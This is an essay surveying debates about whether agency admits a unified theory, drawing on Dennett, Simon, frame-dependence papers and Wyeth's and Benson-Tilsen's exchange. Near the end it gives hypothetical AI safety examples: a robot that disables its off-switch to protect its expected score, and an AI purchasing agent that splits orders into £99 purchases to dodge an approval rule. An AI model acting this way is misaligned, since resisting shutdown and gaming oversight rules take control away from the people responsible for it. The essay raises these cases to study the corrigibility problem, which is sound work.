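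Expected utility maximisation may have anomalies of both sorts. Describing the outcomes more finely can deal with some awkward preferences, as commenters suggested for Garrabrant's married couple, and this leaves the theory much as it was. The time that thinking takes looks harder to accommodate. If the tea-maker has to decide how long to spend deciding, that decision takes time as well, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. This problem might call for a new theory, but it doesn't show that the new theory would be clean.

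Ngo accepted that his argument depended on a clean theory of bounded agents existing, and came to see this as the main point of disagreement. Wyeth's claim about other sciences is also too strong. Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation is about as elegant as anything in physics, and it covers machines made of relays, valves or silicon. A compact theory can therefore cover things that share no mechanism, at least if it ignores how fast they run.

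### From bounded to unbounded

The commenter who brought up Einstein's clocks also argued that flawed theories are replaced by more general ones outside physics too. The new theory normally gives the same answers as the old one wherever the old one worked. Special relativity, for example, agrees with Newton at low speeds. Likewise, a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as an agent's resources grow without limit.

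Wyeth replied that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to be like, but not that one exists. The commenter said it was never meant as a proof, only as a reason not to treat physics as a special case.

The requirement that a theory match expected utility maximisation in the limit of unlimited time is also easy to meet. Suppose one theory predicts that someone with b seconds to choose a drink loses 2/b units of utility through haste, and another predicts a loss of 2/b². Both losses shrink towards zero as b grows, so both theories meet the requirement. But with two seconds to choose, the first predicts a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0.5. A list of a thousand unrelated rules of thumb would also meet the requirement if each rule stopped applying once the agent had enough time to do without it.

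AIXI may not be the right limit for embedded agents, since an agent that is part of its world remains smaller than that world no matter how much time and memory it has.

### Biology before and after Darwin

Benson-Tilsen objected that one could have made the same argument from the literature about biology before Darwin, when naturalists had also written a great deal and shared many concepts. He had looked for useful ideas about agency in several fields and found little.

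Wyeth thought this might be the crux. He noted that biologists before Darwin had no good answer to some central questions, such as where species come from, and wondered whether he would have mistaken Lamarck's account of adaptation for a mature theory. He suspected that the study of agency is now more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but said he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. He also called Lamarck a contemporary of Darwin, which would make the period of doubt short. Lamarck published his best-known account in 1809, the year Darwin was born and fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*.

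Benson-Tilsen illustrated the point with Linnaeus, who classified living things in the eighteenth century. A biologist of the time could have said truthfully that the subject had gained a conceptual scheme it used to lack, but would have been wrong to conclude that no later insight could make the scheme look poor. This is a fair warning against complacency, but one could give it in any field, including those in which no great simplification ever comes.

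The history of biology after Darwin is more informative. Few biologists noticed Gregor Mendel's 1866 work on inheritance until 1900, and many then saw it as a rival to natural selection, because Mendel's peas were either round or wrinkled while Darwin had relied on small differences. In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors acting together could produce smooth variation, as in human height, and over the next few decades biologists combined the two theories. Models of different aspects of a subject can therefore seem to conflict for years, even shortly before someone unifies them.

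Unification also left much of biology unchanged. Nobody can derive the workings of a kidney from natural selection and genetics, so physiologists still need their own models. Biology has had a unified theory since the middle of the twentieth century if such a theory only has to provide a few principles that connect separate models, but not if it has to yield an account of every aspect of its subject.

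Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than it first seemed. Wyeth thinks one person could build a unified picture of agency from existing work, and that it would explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps slightly worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar and wondered whether they disagreed after all. He accepts that there is probably no elegant and complete theory of bounded rationality, but thinks one could still compress the important parts a great deal.

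His example is a laptop's operating system. It has to handle a keyboard, a screen, a wireless connection and several kinds of memory, and no theory could remove all that detail. But programmers write it in layers and use general ideas about algorithms, which makes it far easier to understand than unstructured machine code. However, an operating system is understandable partly because people designed it to be, and nobody designed bacteria or most people's habits of thought.

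The two also disagree about which biological systems resemble agents. Benson-Tilsen thinks almost nobody has addressed the fundamental question of what determines a mind's effects. Wyeth doubts that the question has a clean general answer, and compares it to asking what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops. Benson-Tilsen replies that neither is enough like a mind. He says an embryo is fairly easy to disrupt and won't return to its course, while a mind can aim itself.

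This underestimates embryos. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the cells of two-celled sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could grow into a complete, smaller larva. But Benson-Tilsen is right that aiming at something can make a system easier to predict. If someone hides the kettle, the tea-maker will look for it or boil water in a pan, and an observer can predict that she will have tea without knowing which she will do. A theory of agents based on their goals may therefore be simpler than their mechanisms would suggest, but only to the extent that the agents are good at achieving those goals.

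Biology and physics also each have an advantage that the study of agency lacks, which the people who drew the analogies didn't discuss. Living things all use DNA because they inherited it from common ancestors, but people, companies and chess programs have no such ancestor. They may have less in common than living things do, and what they do share probably comes from the problems they face. Physicists have a different advantage, because all electrons are identical. The histories of biology and physics show that unification can come late and unexpectedly, but we can't infer from them whether agency will be unified.

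### Impossible, distant or inelegant

People who doubt that there will be a unified theory may mean that it is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that it would be inelegant. The exchange over Wyeth's essay often conflates these claims, although they need different evidence.

Wyeth comes closest to saying that a unified theory is impossible when he remarks that the search for principles and connections may have no end. But a short list of principles can yield endless results, as it does in arithmetic. Showing that no theory could cover bounded agents would require something like a proof. Wyeth doubts there is an elegant and complete theory because of ideas from theoretical computer science, but he doesn't offer a proof in the exchange. He also thinks that Kosoy and Appel, who are working on agency as a whole, should carry on, which suggests he isn't sure they will fail.

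Benson-Tilsen's failure to find what he was looking for suggests that a theory is far off. One commenter wanted one slogan for the worry that the practical science of minds is far behind the physics of solids and liquids, and another for the worry that expected utility might be wrong even for ideal agents. The science could be immature even if expected utility is exactly right for ideal agents. A distant theory could also be elegant, since it might take a century to find one that fits on a page.

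Wyeth predicts that a theory of bounded agents would be inelegant. That could mean that its principles would be long and untidy, or that short principles would have untidy consequences. Newton's law of gravitation is an example of the second. It implies that two bodies alone in space follow simple curves, but for three bodies the same law generally gives no comparably simple formula, so astronomers calculate their paths step by step.

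Agency could be like this. A few principles might cover every bounded agent, while a separate model of eye movements would still be better for predicting how people make tea. Wyeth makes a related suggestion in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, that a theory's elegance and generality may trade off against its usefulness. He finds Markov decision processes much less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but thinks they have probably been far more useful. The variety of mechanisms he points to is good evidence that any theory of bounded agents would have untidy consequences, but much weaker evidence that its principles would be untidy.

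## Agency as a way of describing systems

Wyeth and Ngo disagree about how clean a theory of agents could be, but both assume that there are agents for it to describe. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. They think whether something is an agent may depend partly on who is describing it, just as whether something is a landmark depends partly on who is trying to find the way. A bacterium and a company could then both be agents without having much in common, and a unified theory would have no single kind of thing to explain.

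### Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as having beliefs and desires, works out which ones it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, anyone who knows chess can use the intentional stance to predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, while predicting the move by following the currents in the computer's circuits would be impractical.

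Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict it this way, and that no deeper fact about its insides is necessary. He denied that this makes agency exist only in the observer's mind. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list.

Suppose someone records 1,000 occasions on which the tea-maker goes left or right around the kitchen table. A list of her choices takes 1,000 bits. If the assumption that she wants to reach the kettle quickly predicts 950 of the choices correctly, an efficient code needs only about 286 bits to record which predictions failed, plus perhaps 50 to state the assumption. The saving of more than 600 bits exists whether or not anybody notices it. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground saves no bits beyond those already saved by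 using the law of gravity.

Dennett accepted that two people could attribute different beliefs to someone and predict her equally well, each making different mistakes, with no fact to settle who was right. He thought the patterns in behavior that these attributions describe are real but needn't be unique. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes a similar view of simple goals. On this view, a pocket calculator doesn't have the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't keep seeking or restoring any state, so attributing the goal to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

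### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a stronger claim. They take agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they set four conditions for it. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt what it does to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A reference frame is the set of all four choices. A thermostat, for example, can pass or fail each condition:

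| Condition | A frame in which the thermostat passes | A frame in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall is one system | The box is just a part of the heating system |
| Source of action | The model starts with the thermostat's switch | The model includes the person who set the dial |
| Goal | Any temperature it restores is a goal | A goal must be something it can represent |
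| Adaptation | Any change in its output counts | Only a change in its rule counts |

Abel and colleagues begin their argument about boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Someone holding a stick can use it to feel her way or to push things, and one could reasonably count the stick as part of her or part of her surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, one can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or around only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal policy can depend on where one draws the boundary.

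Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causes the model includes, even though a bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement and a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not. Attributing a goal to a system also requires a choice, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. Some principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, has to rule out describing a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts also depends on how one describes it. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but it always gives the same response to the same reading, so one can also describe it as never changing.

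Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim than that the choices have to be made. Most of their examples show only that there is more than one plausible frame, not that the frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring their view close to Dennett's. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical so far and that someone still has to define a reference frame mathematically.

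### What each field puts into its agents

If frames are chosen for their usefulness, researchers who want to predict different things may need different ones. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares six fields on this basis. In this draft taxonomy, attributing memory or strategic reasoning to a system is a way of compressing its behaviour. Each added feature complicates the model, so it belongs there only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the complexity.

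| Field | Typical model | Memory | Strategic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | Players who reason a few steps ahead about one another | Necessary | Necessary, but limited |
| Evolutionary theory | Strategies that spread according to their success | A little is enough | Simple reactions are enough |
| Developmental biology | Cells with local goals that coordinate | Necessary | Goals can emerge without it |
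| AI and robotics | Programs that plan and learn | Necessary | Necessary |
| Control theory | Feedback loops that correct errors | A little is enough | Error correction is enough |
| Cognitive science | A mind that processes information | Necessary | Necessary |

Evolutionary theorists, for example, can model the spread of antibiotic resistance with the replicator equation, in which the share xᵢ of strategy i changes at the rate

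dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where fᵢ is the strategy's fitness and f̄ is the average. If a tenth of the bacteria are resistant, with a fitness of 1.5 against 1 for the rest, the average is 1.05 and the resistant share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The colony may look as if it is planning its defence, but the equation doesn't need any bacterium to plan.

Hallgren also discusses the slime mould *Physarum*, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. It spreads through the whole maze and then withdraws from the dead ends. A developmental biologist might describe this as a decision by cooperating regions of the cell, and a computer scientist as a search algorithm, while a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it was agency at all. For a control theorist, Hallgren proposes

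dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the density of the mould in tube i, ρᵢ* is a target that depends on the available food, and the sum runs over neighbouring tubes. The α term corrects errors, and the β term spreads material between tubes.

This model seems to predict the mould's behaviour incorrectly. Suppose two neighbouring tubes have targets of 1 and 0, and α equals β. Their densities settle at 2/3 and 1/3, so in the model the mould never fully leaves the dead end. A better feedback model might fix this, but the example shows that usefulness is a demanding standard even though researchers choose what to predict, because their model may still fail to predict it.

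Hallgren treats the differences between fields as evidence of different modelling problems, and isn't looking for a unified theory. But the comparison also lists goals and limits on computation as features that all six fields need. Hallgren calls the list illustrative, and "goal" may not mean the same thing in every field, since it means fitness in evolutionary theory and a set temperature or speed in control theory. Still, even this much overlap would be unlikely if the fields had nothing in common.

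### Unclear edges and several dimensions

"Agent" might name a cluster of properties that often occur together, none of which is strictly necessary. Agency would then not be a single, well-defined property, but it need not depend on a frame. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. All seven include autonomy, goals and an effect on the environment, but not all explicitly include generality, the ability to work across different tasks. On the cluster view, people could know everything about a bacterium and still disagree about whether to call it an agent, just as they can disagree about whether a man with thin hair is bald.

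Another view is that agency has several dimensions, so there may be no answer to which of two systems is more of an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, suggests that describing systems along such dimensions may be better than looking for a canonical definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a level from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3 for both when it can use tools. The language model gets 3 for generality and the car gets 2, and both get 4 for goal complexity.

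Dung uses five dimensions. Goal-directedness means seeking or restoring certain states, and autonomy means starting to act without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, learning. Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help. Planning depends on how far ahead a system can make connected decisions, and intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks may require the ability to reflect on them. Dung says that even bacteria have the first three in a minimal form but lack the last two. Extending this scheme to some other borderline cases gives rough profiles:

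| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Runs unprompted, doesn't learn | Low, through a heater | None | None |
| Bacterium | Low | Low | Low, but direct | None | None |
| Ant colony | Moderate | High | High in its surroundings | Little | None |
| Company | High | High | High, through its staff | High | Disputed |
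| Language model with tools | High within a task | Usually starts when prompted | High in software | High within a task | Disputed |

An ant colony has more autonomy than a language model but is worse at planning, so neither is more of an agent overall. A company's efficacy is harder to judge because a company can act only through its employees. It has a great deal of efficacy if they count as part of it and none if they don't.

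Even dimensions with the same name can measure different things. Dung thinks ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone writes to it, and that language models without tools lack efficacy because they only produce text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 on both, since it can write its answers unaided and influence the people who read them. The three don't disagree about what ChatGPT does. Scoring it on several dimensions avoids the question of whether it is an agent, but someone still has to choose the dimensions and decide what counts as a high score.

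### A mouse on ice

Some researchers think experiments can show whether something is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't trying to block anything.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ice is slippery, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

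0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. It should therefore choose right.

An experimenter now changes how the world works and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, choosing left has the 0.70 probability of getting the cheese, and a mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. The mouse should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both change at once, it should still choose right.

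These changes show that the mouse responds to its surroundings, but not whether it wants the cheese or just likes being on the right-hand square. The experimenter can find out by giving it cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into a general procedure and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best choice, which is unlikely to be true of a real mouse.

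Their criterion classifies some systems differently from the intentional stance. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. A single bacterium has no obvious way of learning to stop, so it may count as an agent only when considered together with its evolution. A language model would meet the criterion without any retraining if it stopped using a command after reading that the command now deleted files.

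The test still depends on a frame, and Abel and colleagues cite it in support of their own view. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are in the model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and it gives correct readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings makes it the goal. But once the variables are fixed, the experiment determines the answer, regardless of the experimenter's preferences.

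### Agents that draw their own boundaries

Biologists and philosophers of biology have a different reason for thinking that agency belongs to the system. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that an agent must define itself as an individual, be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. They define an agent as an organisation that does all this and thereby helps to sustain itself. A cell's chemistry, for example, makes the membrane that keeps that chemistry together. Some things are good or bad for such a system regardless of what an observer wants from it.

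Being an active source is hard to define precisely. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with small movements of its wings, so a definition that requires agents to supply the energy for their actions fits it poorly. Measuring what influences what is also difficult, because the bird and the wind affect each other continuously.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent has to draw its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument works against the view that being an agent is just being described as one. It works less well against Dennett, because the tea-maker's choices would be just as predictable if nobody were there to predict them.

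Abel and colleagues base their four conditions largely on this definition, but they require only that an agent have a boundary, not that it maintain one. An observer can draw many boundaries around a cell, but the cell doesn't maintain all of them. Showing that having a boundary depends on a frame therefore doesn't show that maintaining one does.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy and argues that agents have their own form of causation. If this is right, agency is a natural kind. But the biological definition and the causal criterion count different things as agents. A bacterium maintains itself but may not change its policy when its actions stop working, while a language model can change its policy but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Perhaps only one of these definitions is right, or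 perhaps "agent" covers at least two kinds of thing that happen to occur together in animals.

### Strong boundaries and moving trains

A more general objection is that the argument for frame-dependence would also apply to geology. Measuring the mass of a mountain requires choosing a boundary too, but nobody concludes that geology is a matter of perspective. Some separations in nature are also measurably stronger than others. Potassium is about 30 times as concentrated inside a typical human cell as outside it, but its concentration is much the same on either side of an imaginary line through the middle of the cell.

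Abel and colleagues could reply that we still have to decide what to measure, since the membrane holds back potassium but lets oxygen through. That's true, but the decision leaves little room for arbitrary choices. Someone who wants to explain how the cell stays alive has good reason to choose potassium, and she can then find the boundary by measuring it. Measuring the flow of information might similarly help locate the boundary of a company, since staff share documents with one another that they don't show to customers, though this boundary would probably be much less sharp.

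Even if agency depends on a frame, it could still have a unified theory, because velocity also depends on a frame and has had one for centuries. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and neither figure is more correct than the other. Adding or subtracting the train's velocity converts one into the other, and the laws of mechanics are the same in both frames. Some facts are also the same in both, such as how quickly the passenger is catching up with someone ahead of her.

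A theory of agency could work in the same way. It would have to define a frame, show how a description changes from one frame to another, and identify what stays the same. The thermometer example illustrates a little of this. If we leave out the decision variable, the "decision" label moves to the variables it directly affects, and if we leave out a goal variable, the "goal" label moves to its direct causes. Throughout the example, one variable is still the decision and a later one in the chain is still its goal.

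Nobody has similar rules for boundaries or adaptation, and the comparison with velocity may not hold for them. Physicists can recover every prediction using either the train or the ground as a frame. But if someone describes the tea-maker as a collection of molecules, her goal may disappear from the description, and no known rule would recover it. A unified theory of agency might therefore have to explain why some frames make a system so much easier to predict than others, which mechanics never needed to do.

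## The case for studying one aspect at a time

Some descriptions make the tea-maker easier to predict because they divide her into pieces with few connections between them. If agency divides like this, researchers can make progress on perception or planning without waiting for a theory of everything agents do. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, psychology and early AI, worked out a general condition for safely studying one part of something at a time.

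### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the others affect it, but only through totals or averages.

His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. A difference in temperature between cubicles in the same room halves every 21 minutes, while a difference between the rooms halves every 35 hours:

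| Time | Cubicles in the cooler room | Cubicles in the warmer room |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10°C and 20°C | 20°C and 30°C |
| 2 hours | Both about 15°C | Both about 25°C |
| 2 days | Both about 18°C | Both about 22°C |
| 1 week | Both about 20°C | Both about 20°C |

An engineer studying one room for an afternoon can ignore the other room, while a week-long study of the whole building can ignore the cubicles and use one thermometer per room.

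Very few of the systems one could imagine have this property, but Simon thinks it is common in nature, and he explains why with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches with 1,000 parts and often have to put their work down to answer the phone. One builds stable units of ten parts and joins them into larger units, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart every time. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. (An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000.) Evolution should likewise produce complicated things faster from units that are stable on their own.

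Later researchers were less sure that complicated systems fit this pattern. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, notes that the idea of hierarchy was challenged when people began to apply complexity theory to organisations and societies. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's account of social systems significantly incomplete because he never adopted the assumptions of the newer theory of complex adaptive systems. Simon himself acknowledged that people may notice mainly the systems they can divide into parts. Other systems might require too much calculation for us to understand, in which case nature would look more divisible than it is.

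### What agents would have to be like

This argument applies to agents only if the aspects of agency affect one another slowly, weakly, or in ways that a few numbers can summarise. Some do. The goal of making tea lasts four minutes, while the eyes usually move on within a second, so someone who studies eye movements can treat the goal as fixed. Smelling milk involves a lot of chemistry, but the tea-maker's choice depends only on the probability she ends up with, 0.95 or 0.21.

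Other aspects are harder to separate. Her eyes lead her hands by about half a second, so looking and reaching affect each other about as quickly as either happens. Control theorists have proved that one can sometimes solve such problems separately anyway. Attention is also hard to separate, because everything draws on it. Simon found a similar pattern in economics, where most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. He kept the general picture and treated consumption as an exception. Researchers could treat attention the same way and study each aspect of agency together with the attention it uses.

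Simon was writing about parts, but an aspect of something need not be a part of it. A chair's legs are parts of it, but its weight and comfort are not. If the same neurons help the tea-maker both to perceive and to plan, a theory might still treat perception and planning separately, but her anatomy wouldn't show how to separate them. The watchmaker story doesn't help much with trained AI systems either, because developers don't assemble a neural network from stable units; training adjusts its connections together.

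Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials that each have a hundred settings, shows how much researchers could gain. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. If instead the dials came in pairs, and a pair clicked only when both its dials were right, it would take about 25,000 attempts, which is still manageable. Agency might therefore be worth dividing up even if some of its aspects have to be studied in pairs. But researchers would need something like a click, a way to tell that they have the right theory of planning before they have the right theory of goals.

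### Advisers, tools and executors

The most obvious way to divide the subject is by component. Some AI researchers split an agent into goals, situational awareness (knowing how things stand and which facts matter), planning capacity and implementation capacity, which is whatever lets the agent carry out a plan, such as hands, money or staff. People already get some of these from one another:

| Arrangement | What the client provides | What the other person provides |
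|---|---|---|
| A coach suggests how to change careers | Goals, awareness of her situation, implementation | Planning |
| A doctor examines a patient and prescribes treatment at home | Goals, implementation | Awareness, planning |
| A web designer works from a brief | Goals, awareness of why the site matters, the overall plan | Implementation, with some planning of the details |
| An executor carries out a will | Goals | Awareness, planning, implementation |

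Software can fill some of these roles too. A route-planning app plans for one narrow kind of goal, and a voice assistant that books a restaurant is a tool that also does a little planning. The designer of such a system can think about the planner without knowing much about its user.

These examples show that the components can be separate, but in a single person or neural network they may not be. In the table, they are separated by an interface, such as the designer's brief or the text of the will. People have to write that interface, and they often find that they left something out. A client who forgot to mention that half her customers are blind will get a site those customers can't use, however good the designer's planning was.

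People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But a planner can also bring goals of its own, as a financial adviser on commission does, and nobody knows whether we can build a powerful general planner without giving it any aims. If we can't, we will need a joint theory of planning and goals for the agents where the question matters most.

Designers can partly choose whether an agent's functions are separate enough to study one at a time. Wyeth hopes that a better theory would let them replace one large, opaque network with smaller ones that have known jobs, such as predicting and planning, and then divide those further. An agent built this way usually performs somewhat worse, because a single network can share work between functions. Developers who accepted the weaker performance would have an agent for which separate theories were good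 enough.

### One idealisation at a time

Researchers can also divide the subject by what they assume away, as Wyeth does for theories of rational agents in *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. An action theory describes which action is best when the environment responds only to what the agent does. A policy theory describes which policy is best when the environment may be able to read the agent's policy. An agent theory describes how best to build a physical agent, which has limited time and memory.

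Suppose a café owner can tell what rule each customer follows, and serves tea on credit only to those who will pay later. The tea is worth 10 to a customer, paying costs 2, and there is no penalty for not paying. Once a customer has drunk the tea, her best action is to leave without paying, which saves her 2. But someone who always takes the best action at that point never gets any tea and ends up with 0, while someone whose rule is to pay ends up with 8.

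Wyeth doesn't think anyone has found a general solution for policy theory. He also doubts that it matters much in practice, since few agents are simple enough for others to read or copy exactly. He has stronger doubts about agent theory. If the agent is a set of bits in a computer's memory, as in Orseau and Ring's model, then the best set of bits depends on the computer, much as a program written for one operating system may not run on another. He also knows of no algorithm that the model has inspired.

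Researchers can drop some of AIXI's assumptions and keep others, even though *Embedded Agency* treats the difficulties of putting an agent inside its world as closely connected. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers agents that are part of their world but have unlimited computing power. Hutter's AIXItl limits computation but leaves the agent outside its world. Physicists work in a similar way when they ignore air resistance in one calculation and the curvature of the Earth in another.

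The method is less reliable when the assumptions depend on each other. For example, a result that assumes unlimited computation may be of little help in understanding an agent that is smaller than its world. Still, the simplified theories set a standard of understanding even for people who want to replace them. Demski and Garrabrant say they understand how the video-game player Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well.

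### Which simplifications are useful?

Researchers who simplify need a way to tell good simplifications from bad ones. Wyeth suggests asking whether a theory has robust definitions, allows for self-optimisation, and has a continuous relaxation.

A definition is robust if the arbitrary details in it don't matter. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute the same things whether its tape uses two symbols or twenty. Wyeth also wants a theory to stay useful when its assumptions are only roughly true. Linear models, for example, are useful because many things are roughly linear.

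Self-optimisation means that experience can fill in whatever the theory leaves open. Suppose one person expects 90 per cent of milk cartons to be fresh and another expects 10 per cent, each as firmly as if they had already checked ten cartons. If 70 of the next 100 cartons are fresh, their estimates become 72 and 65 per cent. After 1,000 cartons, with 700 fresh, their estimates are 70 and 69 per cent, so the difference between their starting views hardly matters.

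A continuous relaxation replaces an either-or choice with a quantity one can adjust in small steps. The tea-maker's expected utility is 7 if she adds the milk and 6 if she drinks her tea black. If she instead adds it with probability p, her expected utility is 6 + p, so she can tell from the effect of a small increase in p that she should keep increasing it. Nearly all modern machine learning works by making many small adjustments of this kind, so Wyeth doubts that a theory with no continuous relaxation will be much help in building AI.

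He is more confident about some theories than others, and his verdicts are roughly these:

| Theory | Robust definitions | Self-optimisation | Continuous relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's method of prediction | Yes | Yes | Arguably, in the way developers train language models |
| AIXI | Not if the choice of universal computer is bad enough | Only in restricted environments | Partly, in programs that combine tree search with learning |
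| Updateless decision theory, a policy theory | Probably | Doubtful | None known |
| Orseau and Ring's embedded agent | No | No | No good one |

The tests help to explain why Wyeth thinks Markov decision processes have been more useful than AIXI. The central assumption of a Markov decision process is that only the present state matters. This is exactly true of many video games, and it allows fast algorithms, which sometimes work tolerably on robots even though the assumption is only roughly true of them. But Wyeth doesn't expect Markov assumptions to lead to general intelligence, and thinks AIXI may be becoming more useful by comparison as AI systems become more general.

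This comparison is better evidence for simplifying than for studying one aspect at a time, because a Markov decision process includes goals, planning and action together. The test of continuous relaxation also reflects how people build AI now. Turing machines, which move in discrete steps, were useful for decades before anyone trained a continuous version of one.

### Starting from a practical question

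In *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth asks when a theory is useful for building agents, describing them or becoming a better agent, and how closely the answers should be connected. If the answers aren't closely connected, it makes sense to choose a purpose first and study what that purpose requires. Wyeth's purpose is AI safety, and in *We are confused about agency* he recommends working on the confusions that matter for safety.

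One of these is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Suppose a robot expects its plan to score 8 by its present goals, but there is a one in four chance that its owner will switch it off first, for a score of 0. Its expected score is 6 if it leaves the switch alone and 8 if it disables the switch, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables it. Its designers could make it indifferent by giving it 8 points for being switched off. But if the plan's expected score then rose to 9, the robot would disable the switch again, and if the score fell to 7, the robot would prefer to be switched off. It is hard to say what goals would make a robot reliably accept correction.

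Another problem is how to give an AI system concepts that people can read. It is easier to design a powerful learning program than one whose knowledge anyone can inspect, and Wyeth isn't sure what it would mean for knowledge to be inspectable. Following Demski, he groups this problem with corrigibility under trust, because readable concepts would help people trust an AI system and a corrigible system trusts people.

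Wyeth thinks trying to understand minds in general is a poor way to reach these answers. A theory of agency wouldn't be enough, since even agents with a good theoretical basis, such as approximations of AIXI, tend to become opaque as they learn. It may also be unnecessary. Programmers can't check whether an arbitrary program works, but they can write one in a way that lets them prove it does. Similarly, someone who wants a safe AI system might have to understand only the one she is building.

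Benson-Tilsen accepts some of this, including that designers may not have to understand most minds. But he thinks they can't design even one mind without understanding minds somewhat more generally, because the concepts needed for alignment are close to the core of what a mind is. To illustrate, he supposes, with numbers he admits he made up, that a quarter of the core theory is about alignment and that half of alignment belongs to the core theory. Researchers who chose a practical question would then have a smaller problem, but they would still have to work on the core theory.

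### What survives self-modification

Benson-Tilsen's strongest reason concerns agents that can change themselves. He argues that unless researchers understand minds in general, they can't tell which of a mind's elements will last, and so have "no coordinates" for what it really is.

Suppose a company gives an AI purchasing agent a rule that it must ask for approval before making any purchase over £100. The rule works in every test. The agent later rewrites its planning to get more done, and starts to split large orders into purchases of £99. It still follows the rule, but the rule no longer gives anyone control over spending. The person who wrote the rule understood approval well, but not how the agent would come to plan or what else in the agent the rule depended on.

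In his earlier essay *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Benson-Tilsen describes a similar problem inside an agent. If developers removed whatever an AI system seemed to know about how people work, while it still had a use for that knowledge, they would encourage it to develop the same knowledge in a form they couldn't recognise.

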